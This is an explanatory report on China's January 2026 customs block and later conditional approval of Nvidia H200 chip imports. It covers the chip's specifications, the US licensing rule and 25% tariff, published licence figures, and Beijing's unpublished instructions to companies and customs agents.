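# China's block and conditional approval of Nvidia H200 chip imports in January 2026

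## The H200 chip and the controls on it before January 2026

The H200 is a data-centre chip that the US company Nvidia sells for building and running artificial intelligence. In mid-January 2026, Washington formally opened a licensing route for sales to China. The same week, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents, the firms that clear goods for importers, that the chip could not enter the country, according to three people briefed on the matter (Reuters, in The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*). Two weeks later, four people told Reuters that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, under conditions officials were still deciding (The Standard, *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*). In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette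 Kress, said the company had stopped shipping such chips to China (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

### What the H200 does

Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for its users. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire writes that a chip's usefulness for either task depends on how many calculations it completes per second and on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves on and off the chip. In training, a developer runs thousands of linked chips together for a long time, and calculation speed usually determines how fast the work goes.

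Inference is different because a language model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, from memory again. The H200 reads memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading a model with 70 billion parameters that fills 70 gigabytes takes about 15 milliseconds. The calculations for each token, roughly two per parameter, would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's full speed, so nearly all of the time is spent reading memory.

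Operators get around this by serving many users on each pass, which takes more memory because the chip must also hold a running record of every user's conversation. The H200 has 141 gigabytes. Its predecessor, the H100, has the same processor but little more than half the memory. An H100 loaded with a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta has little room left for those records, and the H200's extra memory doubles the output, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nvidia advertises a gain of 1.9 times on the same model.

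Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, while Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has its own platform, CANN. The research group Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature and thinks Huawei's Ascend chips deliver less of their rated performance as a result. Some evidence from Chinese users supports this. McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek who found that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, though on paper it has about three quarters of the processing power. The Institute for Progress says DeepSeek also failed to complete a training run when the authorities required it to work with Huawei. Huawei knows about the problem. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at the company's annual conference, Eric Xu (2025) promised to open CANN to outside developers by the end of 2025.

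Published chip speeds are not all measured the same way. Nvidia's specification sheet rates the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data. Lenovo Press also lists the rate without that assumption, which is half as high. On that basis, the Institute for Progress rates the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, at 296, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* rates the B300, from the newer Blackwell generation, at 4,500. For the Ascend 910C, NDTV's *Trump Okays Nvidia H200 Sales To China* reports a "total processing performance" of 12,032. This measure, used in US export rules, multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so the 910C's 8-bit speed is about 1,500. The 910C's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and the 950DT's come from Xu's speech.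 The H20's memory is calculated from a TrendForce comparison, which says a Huawei chip with 112 gigabytes has 1.16 times as much memory as the H20.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 1,979 | 141 GB at 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 (Hopper, for China) | 296 | about 96 GB |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 268 GB usable, at 8 TB/s |
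| Huawei Ascend 910C (its best in 2025) | about 1,500 | 128 GB at 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (due late 2026) | 1,000 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s |

The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 on these figures, which news reports usually round to six. It costs around $27,000, against $11,500 for the H20, but provides nearly three times the computing per dollar. The H20's slower speed matters much more for training than for inference, which is often limited by memory. Huawei's newer chip is slower than its older one. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei shrank the processor so that China's chip factories could make it with fewer defects. On the schedule Xu announced, Huawei would match the H200's speed in the fourth quarter of 2027.

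### US controls and the H20 episode

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how Nvidia repeatedly designed chips to fit under the limits over the next three years, while BIS changed the limits several times.

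Nvidia's first replacements were the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS changed its limits to use a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, and the new limits covered both replacements. Nvidia then announced the H20 in November 2023, with fewer processing cores but advanced memory.

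Nvidia (2023) announced the H200 in the same month for markets outside China. The chip was well over the export limits from the start, so BIS reviewed any application to send one to China under a "presumption of denial". The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard such a review as a ban in practice.

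In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. This is the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. An H200 contains six stacks of it, of a type that Chinese firms may not buy separately. In January 2025 BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through third countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule.

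That administration was less consistent about the H20. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to obtain a licence for the chip, which amounted to a ban. In August BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds.

Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20, and in September the market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of a 2020 antitrust decision. Accounts of what officials did about purchases vary. Reuters wrote, in a story carried by The Standard, that Beijing "de facto blocked" H20 sales from around August. In a December story, it cited two sources who described pressure on local firms to avoid the H20 and two other Nvidia chips for the Chinese market. The Institute for Progress calls it an import ban. The accounts probably differ because officials dealt with companies directly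 and did not publish a rule, so outsiders had to infer the policy from what industry sources told reporters and from Nvidia's sales. Those sales collapsed, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

This gave both sides reason to be cautious about the H200. American officials had seen that permission to export does not guarantee a sale. Some commentators in China took the H20 as proof that Washington could quickly withdraw access it had just granted, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's survey of the debate there.

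### Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025

On 8 December 2025 President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States would let Nvidia ship H200s to "approved customers in China", under conditions that protected national security. investingLive reproduced the post, which also said that President Xi Jinping had "responded positively" and that "$25%" would go to the United States. A White House official confirmed to Reuters that Trump meant 25%. The same approach would apply to AMD and Intel, but Nvidia still could not sell China its Blackwell chips or the Rubin chips due after them.

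Trump's post did not say how many chips could be shipped, what the conditions were, or what the 25% was a percentage of. *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune, gives the White House official's explanation of how the government would collect the 25%. The chips would go from Taiwan, where the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, to the United States, where the government would charge the 25% as an import tax and carry out a security review before they went on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the charge was an import tax.

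One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that officials saw the H200 as a compromise between a total ban, which they feared would help Huawei, and sales of Blackwell chips, which Trump had refused to allow. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), also relying on a single source, reports that Trump concluded the sale carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. The H200 is well ahead of any single Huawei chip, so this reasoning is easier to defend for whole systems, where Huawei connects 384 Ascend chips in one machine and Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 of its own. But Huawei needs far more chips to match Nvidia's performance, and it struggles to make enough of them.

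Beijing made no commitment in its first public response, in which the foreign ministry said that cooperation with the United States should bring "mutual benefits". Analysts who spoke to Reuters disagreed about what Beijing would do next. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought regulators might soften because the H200 would be "far more useful" to Chinese firms than the H20 had been. Bo Zhengyuan of the consultancy Plenum expected caution and a continued focus on self-reliance. Before Beijing's position was clear, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of the month, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters' sources.

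### The Chinese agencies

Four Chinese bodies come up repeatedly in the reporting on the H200, and their ordinary duties help to explain why.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, steers major investment and reportedly decides on H200 purchases case by case. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the chip and computing industries, so it deals with the internet companies that want Nvidia's chips and the Chinese manufacturers that want to replace those chips with their own. The commerce ministry handles foreign trade policy, including China's own export controls and much of the negotiation with Washington. The General Administration of Customs inspects and clears goods at the border. It can hold up a shipment regardless of what the other three agencies have agreed, though it does not choose which companies may buy a chip.

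It is much less clear how the agencies divided the work on the H200. Reuters asked customs, MIIT and the NDRC about the January block, and MIIT and the commerce ministry about the approvals that followed. None had replied when Reuters published its stories.

### From US licence to delivery

An H200 that reaches a Chinese data centre lawfully has passed through the hands of both governments, and a number that describes one stage can be badly wrong for the next. The main steps are these:

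1. Nvidia applies to BIS for an export licence for a named Chinese customer. Since a rule of January 2026, BIS has considered these applications case by case.
2. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects the 25% charge and an independent laboratory tests them.
3. The Chinese government gives the customer an import approval. If its terms are unsettled or the customer has still to meet them, this is only a conditional approval.
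4. The customer places a firm purchase order, or confirms an earlier one.
5. Nvidia ships the chips towards China, sometimes by way of Hong Kong.
6. Chinese customs clears them, and the customer takes delivery.

In practice, the steps do not always happen in the official sequence. Chinese companies ordered their two million chips in December, before BIS had published its rule or Beijing had approved anyone. An import approval also does not oblige a company to buy. In late January, a source told Reuters that customers were not yet turning their approvals into orders because the terms were too restrictive. Chips can also be held up near the end of the process. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland.

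## What the United States required before an H200 could leave for China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule for the H200 on 13 January 2026 and put it into force two days later. BIS skipped public comment, which US export control law allows it to do. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters that met a list of conditions. Exporters that failed to meet any one of them still faced the presumption of denial, and BIS could refuse even those that met them all.

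The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, justified the change by arguing that selling the H200 to China "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology (BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

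### Which chips and which sales qualified

The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits. Its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second gives a total processing performance of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits, with at least 36,000 and 8,000 respectively.

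BIS probably chose the numbers with AMD in mind. The rule also names AMD's MI325X, which AMD rates at 6,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of about 20,920, just under the limit.

A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia had responded to earlier limits by designing new chips that stayed within them, and this condition seems to rule that out.

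Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that exports from other countries, re-exports and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. So an H200 flown directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would not qualify for case-by-case review, and neither would a Chinese buyer's transfer of its chips to another company in China.

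The presumption of denial also still covers Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Tencent, for example, could hope for a licence to run H200s in Shenzhen but had little hope of getting one for Singapore. Chinese companies could also rent computing from overseas data centres owned by others, but *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

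### The volume limit and American supply

The January rule caps Nvidia's exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the amount it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes these amounts in terms of product shipped, while the binding text defines them by total processing performance. For a single model the limit is the same either way, because every H200 has a total processing performance of 15,832. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American users by the day it applied, it could export up to 500,000.

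The count of US shipments includes every sale from the chip's first commercial sale to the date of the application. Each model has its own limit, and newer Blackwell chips have probably taken over much of the American demand, so the H200's allowance would grow slowly. A chip that Nvidia made only for China, as it did the H20, would get no allowance, because the limit is half of US shipments and it would have none.

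The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay any American order, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also show that the sale will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

Both conditions are easier to meet from stock than from new production. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in December, and these needed no more factory time. To fill the Chinese orders for more than two million, Nvidia would have had to ask TSMC to make more, and TSMC also makes the newer chips that American companies are waiting for.

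BIS relies on the exporter to certify all this and supply supporting data, though it promises to check relevant parts routinely. An exporter can apply and commit to providing the certification later, as long as BIS has it before the chips leave the United States. BIS could therefore grant a licence before it had all the evidence, and a licensed chip might not yet be ready to ship.

### What the buyer had to disclose

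A company does not need to own an H200 to use one, because it can rent time on a chip in someone else's data centre. Knowing who receives the chips is therefore not enough, and much of the customer screening in the rule concerns remote access. The exporter has to:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them;
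- obtain a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and pass it to BIS;
- list the intended cloud customers that are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are;
- describe the physical security where the chips will be.

Buyers that rent out computing, as Alibaba and Tencent do, also need BIS's permission to transfer the weights (parameters) of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would prevent it from doing so with a model trained on licensed H200s unless BIS agreed, although the rule does not mention open publication.

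Nvidia probably could not check most of this for itself. The rule allows it to verify a cloud provider's compliance "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which means asking the buyer. BIS then depends on Nvidia's account of what a Chinese company has told it, and both companies want the sale to go ahead.

### Testing and the 25% tariff

An independent laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample from a batch rather than every chip. It checks that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the exporter declared.

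In its press release, BIS described the testing as a check of "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to assess only technical capabilities. The tests would catch an exporter that sent a more powerful chip than it had described, but they would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer worried about hidden vulnerabilities.

The conditions in the BIS rule don't include a payment to the government. The 25% comes from a separate tariff under Section 232, a provision of US trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. A law firm's note on JD Supra covers both the tariff action and the BIS rule, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the tariff increase applied to chips with the same performance thresholds.

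The BIS rule makes the 25% tariff hard to avoid because Nvidia can get the easier review only for chips exported from the United States, so it has to import them first and pay the tariff. Nvidia described the same sequence to its investors. Sources quoted in Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), a Reuters report, said the chips are routed through the United States mainly to get around the legal ban on export fees.

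For one H200 with an import value of $27,000, roughly the chip's reported price, the sum is:

$27,000 × 0.25 = $6,750

If Nvidia absorbed the tariff, it would keep $20,250. If it added the whole tariff to the price, the buyer would pay $33,750, and the government's $6,750 would be 20% of that. For Nvidia to keep $27,000 while the government took 25% of the buyer's payment, the price would have to be $36,000.

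The 25% tariff is charged on a chip's value when it enters the United States, which may be lower than the price a Chinese customer pays. The government may therefore collect less than 25% of the revenue, which is the share Reuters gave when describing the arrangement Trump negotiated. If a chip had an import value of $20,000 and sold for $27,000, the government would collect $5,000, or about 18.5% of the sale price.

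Even so, this is much more than Washington stood to earn from the H20. A 15% share of an $11,500 chip comes to $1,725.

### Licences from February to May 2026

In February 2026, Nvidia received a licence to ship small numbers of H200s to specific customers in China. By then Chinese customs had told agents that the chip could not enter. Nvidia told investors that it had earned no revenue under the H200 programme and did not know whether China would allow any imports.

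In early March, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the US administration was considering a cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company. AMD's comparable chips would count towards the same cap, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). The published rule contains no per-company cap, so BIS would have to write it into individual licences.

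The Commerce Department seems to have cleared around 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200. Reuters reported the clearance on 14 May, citing three people familiar with the matter, two of whom said each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips. The companies included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* also lists the online retailer JD.com.

The department had also approved a handful of distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn, so customers could buy from Nvidia directly or through a distributor. Lenovo confirmed to Reuters that it was one of several companies approved to sell the H200 in China under Nvidia's export licence. Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips at that point, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV.

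Licences may later have reached a broader group of companies, as Li (2026) described in mid-July in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. That month, Kessler said the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

### The table of 11 May

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the first detailed public licensing figures on 19 November, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) lists 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved in total.

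Companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 25.5%. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, dates the BIS summary to 11 May and gives the number of approved applications as 21.

These totals include AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. The Washington Post counted almost 580,000 Nvidia chips among the approvals, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). That leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

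At $6,750 per chip, the tariff on all the approved Nvidia chips would total about $3.9 billion. To export that many under the 50% limit, Nvidia would need to have shipped nearly 1.16 million H200s to users in the United States. By the same calculation, AMD would need about 600,000 MI325Xs.

Despite the low approval rate, BIS did not necessarily reject the other three quarters. Some applications may have been pending, and others may have overlapped. J News Network reports that Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025, before BIS had issued its rule, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Officials may have reduced the request, or they may have asked Nvidia to submit a new, smaller one, in which case the total requested would count some demand twice.

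The 21 approvals are compatible with the "around 10" companies that Reuters reported three days after the table's date. Reuters' sources were counting Chinese companies that could buy the H200, while the table lists applications, including those for AMD's chip, and one company can have several. Tencent, for example, could have one application for H200s and another for MI325Xs, or separate ones for its subsidiaries. The volumes are also compatible, since ten companies at 75,000 each could buy up to 750,000 H200s, and the approvals came to about 580,000.

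Tencent's 150,000 is harder to explain, because it is twice the reported cap. BIS may have allowed the company 75,000 chips from each manufacturer. AMD's total of about 300,000 would fit this, as it equals four allowances of 75,000. But that would mean officials had dropped the idea, reported in March, of counting both manufacturers' chips towards a single cap. They may instead have treated Tencent's subsidiaries as separate customers.

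The records also marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", according to both J News Network and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). This matches what Reuters' sources said about deliveries in May. The label applied when BIS drew up the records, six months before the committee published them.

### The dispute over who got approval

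Much of the reaction in Washington concerned four companies that the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the approvals for each company. The Korean news site iNews24 gives the dates they joined the list, in an article by 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가*.

| Company | Chips approved | Joined the Pentagon list |
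|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |
| All others | 607,868 | – |

The four account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Reuters this share was "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The figures are for approvals, although McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China".

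The dates weaken the criticism somewhat. Only Tencent was on the Pentagon list while BIS was making these decisions, and its chips were 17% of the total. 정 explains that the list also does not automatically prevent the Commerce Department from granting a licence, because the department keeps a separate list of restricted companies. The January rule forbids sales to military end users, but the export regulations define that term independently of the Pentagon's list. The Commerce Department answered the criticism by pointing to the rule's extra security requirements.

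The committee's second complaint, which bears more directly on the customer checks, was that Nvidia's applications named possible fronts for chip smuggling. The committee cited public reports about these companies. The applications listed two of them, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, as candidates to install data-centre equipment, and Nvidia had rated the risk of chips being diverted through them as low.

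That shows how much the system relies on the exporter's judgement, since the company applying for the licence also assessed the installers. It does not show that either company diverted any chips. An installer handles the hardware after the laboratory in the United States has finished its work and before the buyer's own security arrangements are fully in place.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the department appeared to have approved these exports without much review while delaying other licences for long periods. He called for a public hearing with Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Pressure from senior officials may have contributed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Faster approval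 does not necessarily mean careless review, and by May BIS had still approved only about a quarter of the chips requested.

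## How China stopped the chips at its border in mid-January

China did not publish a ban on the H200 in January 2026. Outsiders know about the block from about ten days of news reports, most based on a few anonymous sources. During that time, a request to hold off on orders became an instruction that the chip could not enter the country.

### From a pause in orders to a closed border

The Information reported on 7 January, citing people familiar with the matter, that Beijing had asked some Chinese technology companies that week to halt their H200 orders. Officials were still deciding whether to let the chips in and wanted to prevent stockpiling in the meantime, according to a Reuters summary of the story in RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. Semafor's *China heightens scrutiny of US tech ties* (2026) describes the halt as temporary.

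Nvidia was preparing for sales at the time. At CES, a trade show in Las Vegas, Jensen Huang said the company had "fired up our supply chain" for the H200 (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). Huang did not expect an announcement from Beijing and said Nvidia would treat purchase orders as the sign of approval. Purchase orders were a poor test, because Chinese companies had placed their December orders without any approval.

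The next day, people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that China planned to approve some H200 imports that quarter for commercial use, but to bar the chip from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies (Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026)). This plan is compatible with the halt if officials wanted to settle who could buy the chip before companies went ahead.

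On Tuesday 13 January, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only under special circumstances, such as university research. Kachwala, who summarised the story for Reuters, writes that it relied on two people with direct knowledge and that the government planned to give more companies the same directive at further meetings.

Reuters reported on 14 January that officials had summoned technology companies to meetings on Tuesday 13 January and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. It also reported that customs authorities had told customs agents that week that the chip was not permitted to enter China. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site that carried the story, cites three sources for each claim. Two people spoke about both, so the account rests on four people. Some of them may also have spoken to The Information, in which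 case the two reports would not be independent.

BIS also issued its H200 rule on 13 January, but the meetings probably came first, because it was only 5 a.m. in Washington when offices in Beijing closed at 6 p.m. The officials at the meetings were therefore probably not responding to the published rule, although they had known since Trump's post in December that Washington meant to allow sales. The date of the customs order is less certain because Reuters' sources said only that it came the same week.

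### One order for goods and another for buyers

The customs order and the purchase guidance took effect at different stages. Customs agents file import declarations for their clients, so they have little reason to accept a job once they know that customs will refuse the chip. That would be true whether the importer was a Chinese internet company, a server maker or a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary.

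Customs may also have contacted importers directly. The regulatory news service MLex reports in *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) that server makers and technology companies were understood to have received a customs notice telling them to halt imports. MLex does not say how many sources it had. If the report is right, the order reached the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers as well as those that use them.

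| | Customs order | Purchase guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Customs agents, and possibly importers | Technology companies that officials called to meetings |
| What it stopped | H200s entering mainland China | Purchases by those companies |
| Exceptions | None reported | "Necessary" purchases |
| Sources | Three people (Reuters) | Three people (Reuters); two people (The Information) |

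The customs order did not apply outside the mainland, so a company could still buy H200s and leave them in Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory. The order also did not affect chips already inside China, and smugglers could ignore it because they do not declare what they carry.

The purchase guidance could affect a company's decisions before any chip left Taiwan, but only if officials had told that company about it. Reuters did not name the companies at the meetings or the agency that summoned them. A smaller firm not yet called in might have heard of the guidance only through the press. Neither measure applied to Nvidia, which could still make H200s and take orders for them.

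Using both measures closed some of these gaps. Under the guidance alone, companies that had not been at a meeting could have kept importing. If officials had issued only the customs order, companies could have kept buying, and a growing stock of paid-for chips outside the border would have put pressure on officials to let them in.

The guidance allowed necessary purchases, but the customs order, as Reuters' sources described it, had no exceptions. A company that persuaded officials it needed H200s would still have had to get them through customs. One of the sources said officials were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development, so they may have intended to block all H200 imports until they had agreed on these.

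### What "necessary" left open

Officials did not define "necessary". The Information called the directive "deliberately vague", and it was unclear who would decide whether a purchase was necessary. Reuters' account could mean that companies should decide for themselves and be ready to defend the decision, while in The Information's account, officials would approve each purchase.

The purpose of the purchase also mattered, and the only example of a permitted purpose in the reports was research and development, particularly with universities. If officials allowed nothing else, Nvidia would have lost nearly all of its expected Chinese sales, because a university laboratory needs far fewer chips than an internet company with millions of users.

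A looser test could have allowed any work that Chinese chips could not yet do well, including much of the training of large models. Some evidence suggests officials were considering such a test. IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, describes frequent meetings at which officials asked large technology groups how they used foreign chips and why domestic ones could not fill certain roles.

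The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests that officials chose a vague word so that they could loosen the restrictions later. They could then let in more chips if Chinese AI developers fell behind, without announcing a change of policy. But a company planning a data centre had to guess whether officials would accept its reasons for buying the chips before it committed money to buildings and power.

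### How an unpublished instruction works

China's General Administration of Customs publishes many of its rules. For example, *海关总署公告 2026 年第 19 号* (2026), or Announcement No. 19 of 2026, dated 9 February, sets out how research goods can enter a technology park in Shenzhen free of import duty. An importer can check whether its goods qualify and cite the text if an officer disagrees. If customs wants to change the rule, it can publish an amendment for everyone to compare with the original.

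Officials gave their instructions on the H200 directly and published nothing, as they had with the H20. A company has good reason to obey such an instruction even without seeing a legal basis for it, because it needs to stay on good terms with the agencies that regulate the rest of its business.

Chinese officials had used the same method on another Nvidia chip in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI. It also told them to cancel existing orders, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025)). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

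An unpublished instruction is easy to reverse because officials can withdraw it privately, with no public text to repeal. In this case, they had also given no reasons that they would have to take back. They can also exempt one company without explaining the decision to its competitors. Two weeks after the customs order, two people told Reuters that China had approved a first batch of H200 imports, mainly for three internet companies, and one of the two people said other companies were queuing for approval (Business Recorder (2026)).

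Williams writes in *Nvidia H200 China purchases face new Beijing limits* that purchases that depend on official discretion can be slower and less predictable, and that officials can also become stricter again without much notice. A company with an approval in January could not be sure it would still have one when its chips arrived.

### What Chinese officials said in public

Chinese officials did not publicly confirm or deny the block that week. After the report of the early-January pause, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China based its development on its own strengths and was willing to maintain dialogue and cooperation. His statement, carried by RTÉ, did not mention H200 orders.

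Transcripts of the Chinese foreign ministry's regular press conferences on 13 and 14 January contain no questions about the H200. On 15 January, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked about Trump's approval of H200 sales and the 25% charge, but not about the customs order. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that China had "made clear its position more than once" on US chip exports and tariffs, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026* (2026).

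It is hard to tell what position Mao meant. In December the ministry had said only that cooperation with the United States should bring mutual benefits, which fits either allowing or blocking the H200. State media were similarly vague about who would make the decision. On the morning of 14 January, Global Times' *Washington reportedly conditionally eases Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) quoted a Chinese expert saying it remained to be seen whether Chinese companies would accept American chips. By then, according to Reuters' sources, officials had told some of those companies not to buy them.

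The ministry was no more open about the reversal. When AFP asked it on 29 January to confirm that China had approved H200 purchases, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to the "competent authorities" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). These presumably included the customs administration and the two ministries that had not answered Reuters' questions about the block.

### A ban or a pause

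Reuters's sources did not know how long the block would last. Officials had given them no reasons for it and had not indicated whether it was a formal ban or a temporary measure. One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", but thought this might change. On 15 January, *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026), a note from Trivium China, a consultancy that specialises in Chinese policy, still treated the matter as unresolved.

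The Decoder took the stricter guidance as evidence that Beijing had put its chip industry ahead of its AI developers. But on 15 January, Nikkei Asia reported that the government was drafting rules on the total volume of advanced AI chips companies could buy from foreign makers. Two people familiar with the matter said the rules would allow some Nvidia sales, according to Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). The first approvals could come by the end of the month.

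Trade figures cannot show whether China imposed a permanent ban or a two-week pause, because in mid-January there were no licensed H200s for Chinese customs to turn away. Nvidia did not receive its first H200 licence for China until February, and on 24 February a Commerce Department official, David Peters, told a congressional committee that the company had yet to sell any of the chips there (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).

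Reuters' sources described an instruction not to let the chips in, but did not mention any shipment that customs had stopped. Some later accounts missed this distinction. Braun, for example, writes in *H200 in China* that the chips were being held up at the border.

Nikkei Asia's account best fits what happened next, because Reuters reported the first approvals on 28 January. But the border did not fully reopen, and a large stock of H200s was still waiting in Hong Kong in November.

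### Orders already placed

Reuters could not establish whether the January directives covered existing orders. Under the purchase guidance, a company that had ordered chips in December could argue that it had already bought them, while an official could answer that it should cancel the order. In the RTX Pro 6000D case, the regulator had reportedly told companies to cancel existing orders.

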